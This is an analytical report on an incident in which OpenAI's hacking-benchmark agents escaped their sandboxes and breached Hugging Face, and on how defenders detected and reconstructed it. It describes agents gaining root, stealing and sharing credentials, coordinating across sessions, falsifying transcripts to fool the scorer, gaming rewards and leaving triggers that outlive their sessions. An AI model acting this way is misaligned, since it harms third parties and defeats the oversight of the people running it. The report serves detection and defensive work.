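When Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a possibly affected customer. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face login keys among files that the agents had stored externally, and asked for help revoking them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which recounts OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that Hugging Face had already revoked the keys because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the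 address of OpenAI's mirror while investigating. The companies had to compare their records to connect the two cases.

### How Hugging Face noticed, and what it could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits language models with detecting the break-in. The company's monitoring system uses them to separate security signals from everyday noise, and the connection between several signals revealed the break-in. The disclosure doesn't list the signals or say how many harmless events the system also flagged.

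Normal activity was easier to define at Hugging Face than at OpenAI, because the agents entered through workers that only processed datasets. Elastic recommends alerts when such a worker starts a shell or requests cluster secrets. It also recommends alerts for the use of stolen credentials and for connections to unusual destinations.

Detection was not immediate, though. Hugging Face's worker first returned secrets at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, and the last recovered action was about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, July 13. One of Hugging Face's remedies was to ensure that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend delayed the response, although the disclosure does not include the time of the first alert.

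Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. According to its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents had taken over a sandbox that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base. While stopping the break-in, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it. Hugging Face then matched the logged commands with records from its own workers and servers, and grouped about 17,600 actions into 6,280 clusters.

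Responders first sent the logs to commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. It deciphered most of the encrypted attack code, and the analysis took hours instead of days. Operators who plan to use language models on attack logs should therefore test in advance whether the models will process them.

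Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and the network |
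| July 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Removing data, keeping access and cleaning up |

The first two days account for 28% of the actions in the timeline. They came before the first known breach of Hugging Face's workers, so Hugging Face's sensors could have recorded few of those actions. These early actions are in the timeline mainly because the agents left logs that responders could retrieve, which is unlikely to happen in every incident.

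Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). A monitor that counts failures might detect such a campaign, but Hugging Face also told Fortune that agents quickly replace failed attempts and leave defenders more evidence to interpret. Adrien Carreira, one of the timeline's writers, pointed out that every destructive cloud command was a dry run, a request to simulate an action without performing it. A rule triggered only by damage would have missed them.

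Elastic lists other signs that Hugging Face's responders noticed. Agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled steps with malformed commands, and left the benchmark's name in their searches. Elastic advises using them as context rather than grounds for blocking. These signs would help an analyst recognise an agent, but ordinary coding agents also repeat commands and make syntax errors.

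SC World's *Dead drops in public* describes how a security firm outside both companies detected a small part of the attack when its monitoring found two public repositories where the agents stored files. The firm retrieved 510 of 544 objects, including attack tools and stolen files. Their upload times span eight hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the 108-hour campaign.

Even a detailed record of commands left the agents' purpose unclear. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that they mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many could already produce the right answer by cheating but believed the scorer would reject it. Hugging Face also described a single agent, while METR counted about 700 that took part in the attack.

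### Many agents, one shared mirror

A detector that examines each session separately would have missed much of the important activity in July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents in separate sandboxes, and about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board between July 8 and July 13.

Agents could pass each stage of an attack to one another, so a single session often contained only a fragment. These four sessions come from OpenAI's report:

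| Session | What the agent did | What its own record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found 14 exposed Hugging Face login keys and posted them to the board | Any break-in |
| 2 | Got a Hugging Face worker to return its secrets, without running commands on it | The later spread through the clusters |
| 3 | Took a stolen login key from the board and read ten protected rows of a dataset | The theft of the key |
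| 4 | Read four files of stolen results from a public dataset | Any contact with the workers that produced them |

The fourth session would be especially hard to flag, because reading a public dataset is ordinary behaviour for an agent and only the record of another session shows that the files were stolen. A separate provenance graph for each sandbox would not link the theft to this session either, because the stolen data passed from one sandbox to the next through an outside service.

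Some harmful sessions also looked like ordinary failures. METR found that agents recruited others to run risky experiments for the group when those others had little of their budget left. Several of these agents crashed or ended their own runs. Others set up automatic triggers that sent information to the board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. A monitor that stops recording when the agent finishes would miss those messages, much as AgentSight would miss a job that `cron` starts an hour later.

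The signal was much clearer on the mirror than in any one sandbox. By July 20, the part of its cache that the agents used for messages contained about 20 million files and directories. Around 1.2 million belonged to messages or to files that agents had split into pieces. From a sample, METR estimated that over 90% of the rest were related to cheating on hacking tasks and less than 5% looked like normal use. The estimates are rough because a language model chose the sample, but an error of several percentage points would make little difference.

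The 1.2 million entries average about 1,000 for each of the 1,200 agents over several days. A limit on each session might not catch that, since installing software also creates many cache entries. A monitor that totaled activity across the whole mirror would have shown far more abuse than normal use. GitLab's advice to monitor the mirror itself fits this case.

Tracing the activity to individual agents was harder. After OpenAI removed the shared login, agents created the new message board without logging in, so the mirror had no account name to record. METR instead searched the agents' transcripts for the actions that had written each message. Identifying which agent had done what required both the mirror's records and the application log.

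An operator could also examine sessions on unsolved tasks first. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. If sessions were spread evenly across tasks, reviewing only those on unsolved tasks would cut the work by more than three-quarters and still cover most of the tasks discussed. This rule is based on hindsight from one incident, so it may work less well on the next.

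### Records that agents changed or lost

The application log was not fully reliable either. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and some found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. METR found altered tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All of the alterations were small and obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

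OpenAI's report seems to contradict this. It states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors use. The two reports may refer to different attempts or different logs. METR's finding is more specific because it includes a count and examples from transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

Host records could expose this kind of falsification, just as they can expose a false claim that tests ran. But the agents escaped their containers to alter the tool calls, so a sensor within their reach might have recorded false data too.

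Other gaps had more ordinary causes. When a container reset, the transcript lost its most recent activity, and some transcripts ended early. The transcripts METR received also had start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated those and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Missing times would be a serious problem for systems that match tool calls to system calls within half a second. Recording an exact time for every tool call takes few resources and would have made this investigation much easier.

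METR believes its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. Most were so long that researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and tended to accept the point of view of the agent in the transcript. METR didn't catch the model lying but isn't confident that researchers would have noticed.

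### Smaller cases that reviewers found later

OpenAI discovered other cases by reviewing past logs and the reasoning that models write before they act. On May 26, agents in a separate training run had approved but limited web access through a cache. They used exposed login keys to build a relay on Hugging Face's public hosting service, then sent a Google search through it. The cache recorded the requests, so OpenAI could later date each step to the minute, but recording them did not in itself alert anyone. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July break-in.

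In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a locally hosted social media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself root access and changed it. Training rewarded the result, which may have encouraged similar behaviour later. OpenAI found the case by reviewing the agent's reasoning. A host sensor could also have recorded the change in privileges.

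A third agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It obtained the original anyway, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, it briefly questioned whether this was allowed. Here too, the output alone looked like success. The reasoning revealed the cheating, and a record of where the copied files came from might have too.

### Why the incident gives no detection rates

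Nobody can calculate a true- or false-positive rate from these reports, because OpenAI and Hugging Face did not publish how many harmful sessions their sensors missed or how many harmless ones they flagged. An operator also can't tell whether the port-sweep alert was one of three that month or one of 3,000, and that number affects how reasonable it was to let the run continue.

METR's figures don't measure how often agents behave this way elsewhere. Roughly 1,200 agents among tens of thousands joined the board, but they worked on a hacking benchmark with reduced safeguards, and some of their tasks were impossible. METR also received mainly transcripts that mentioned the board, so agents that broke the rules on their own could be missing from its data.

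Incidents that become public are easier to detect than average, since somebody has to notice them first. The agents overloaded the mirror and attacked a company that had its own security team. A single agent that quietly copied an answer from outside might have given nobody a reason to investigate. OpenAI found cases in old training logs that suggest such episodes exist, but searching logs can miss kinds of behaviour that the search wasn't designed to find.

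No one ran a second set of sensors during the attack to see whether it would have done better. Elastic replayed the incident through its own products, using invented data based on public reports. The exercise shows which rules match the published descriptions, but not whether those rules would have fired on the real workers or how many false alarms would have surrounded the real alerts. METR's investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's response, so most of what is known about OpenAI's detection comes from OpenAI.

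### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's remedies address both the missing alerts and the slow response:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Agents gained root without a reported alert | More host sensors, to detect unusual behaviour and gains in privileges |
| A shared service offered a way around network limits | Two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, and tighter limits on shared services |
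| A refused connection led to no reported alert | Alerts for attempts to get around network limits as well as successes |
| Monitoring differed between research systems | A common minimum covering identity, network and cluster-control activity |
| Staff took hours to stop the runs | Tools that stop all runs of a given workload, agent or task |

OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch, such as a fake login key. Harmless sessions should rarely set them off, which avoids much of the false-alarm problem that comes with rare attacks. The agents in July collected and shared real login keys, so they might well have tried a fake one. However, a curious but harmless agent could also try it, and agents that share notes could warn each other once one of them recognised the decoy.

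The biggest change is wider monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI already had such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

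The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to pause a run. On June 27, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. If OpenAI had applied the new rule to the alert of July 19, a pause would have been due at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But staff would have had to identify the right run by then, and OpenAI linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. The tools for stopping whole groups of runs should help, because responders could pause all the likely candidates at once.

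OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began when the worker first returned secrets, the page would have come before 04:38 on July 10. An agent posted the 14 Hugging Face login keys to the board about five hours after that time, so a quick response could have stopped the attack before the agents could get in.

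The estimate is plausible because the agents' reasoning was very explicit. One agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked key and that this was "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI made the estimate after the fact, and during its investigation it improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. It gives no false-alarm rate. The estimate also covers only when staff would have been paged, and they had already received a genuine alert on June 27 without stopping the run.

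Reasoning monitors also depend on agents continuing to write down what they intend. METR found that agents that worked hard to falsify their tool records showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and at least one doubted that anyone logged it. An agent that expected a monitor to read its reasoning might write down less of it, but it would still have to make system calls to gain root and send packets to reach Hugging Face.
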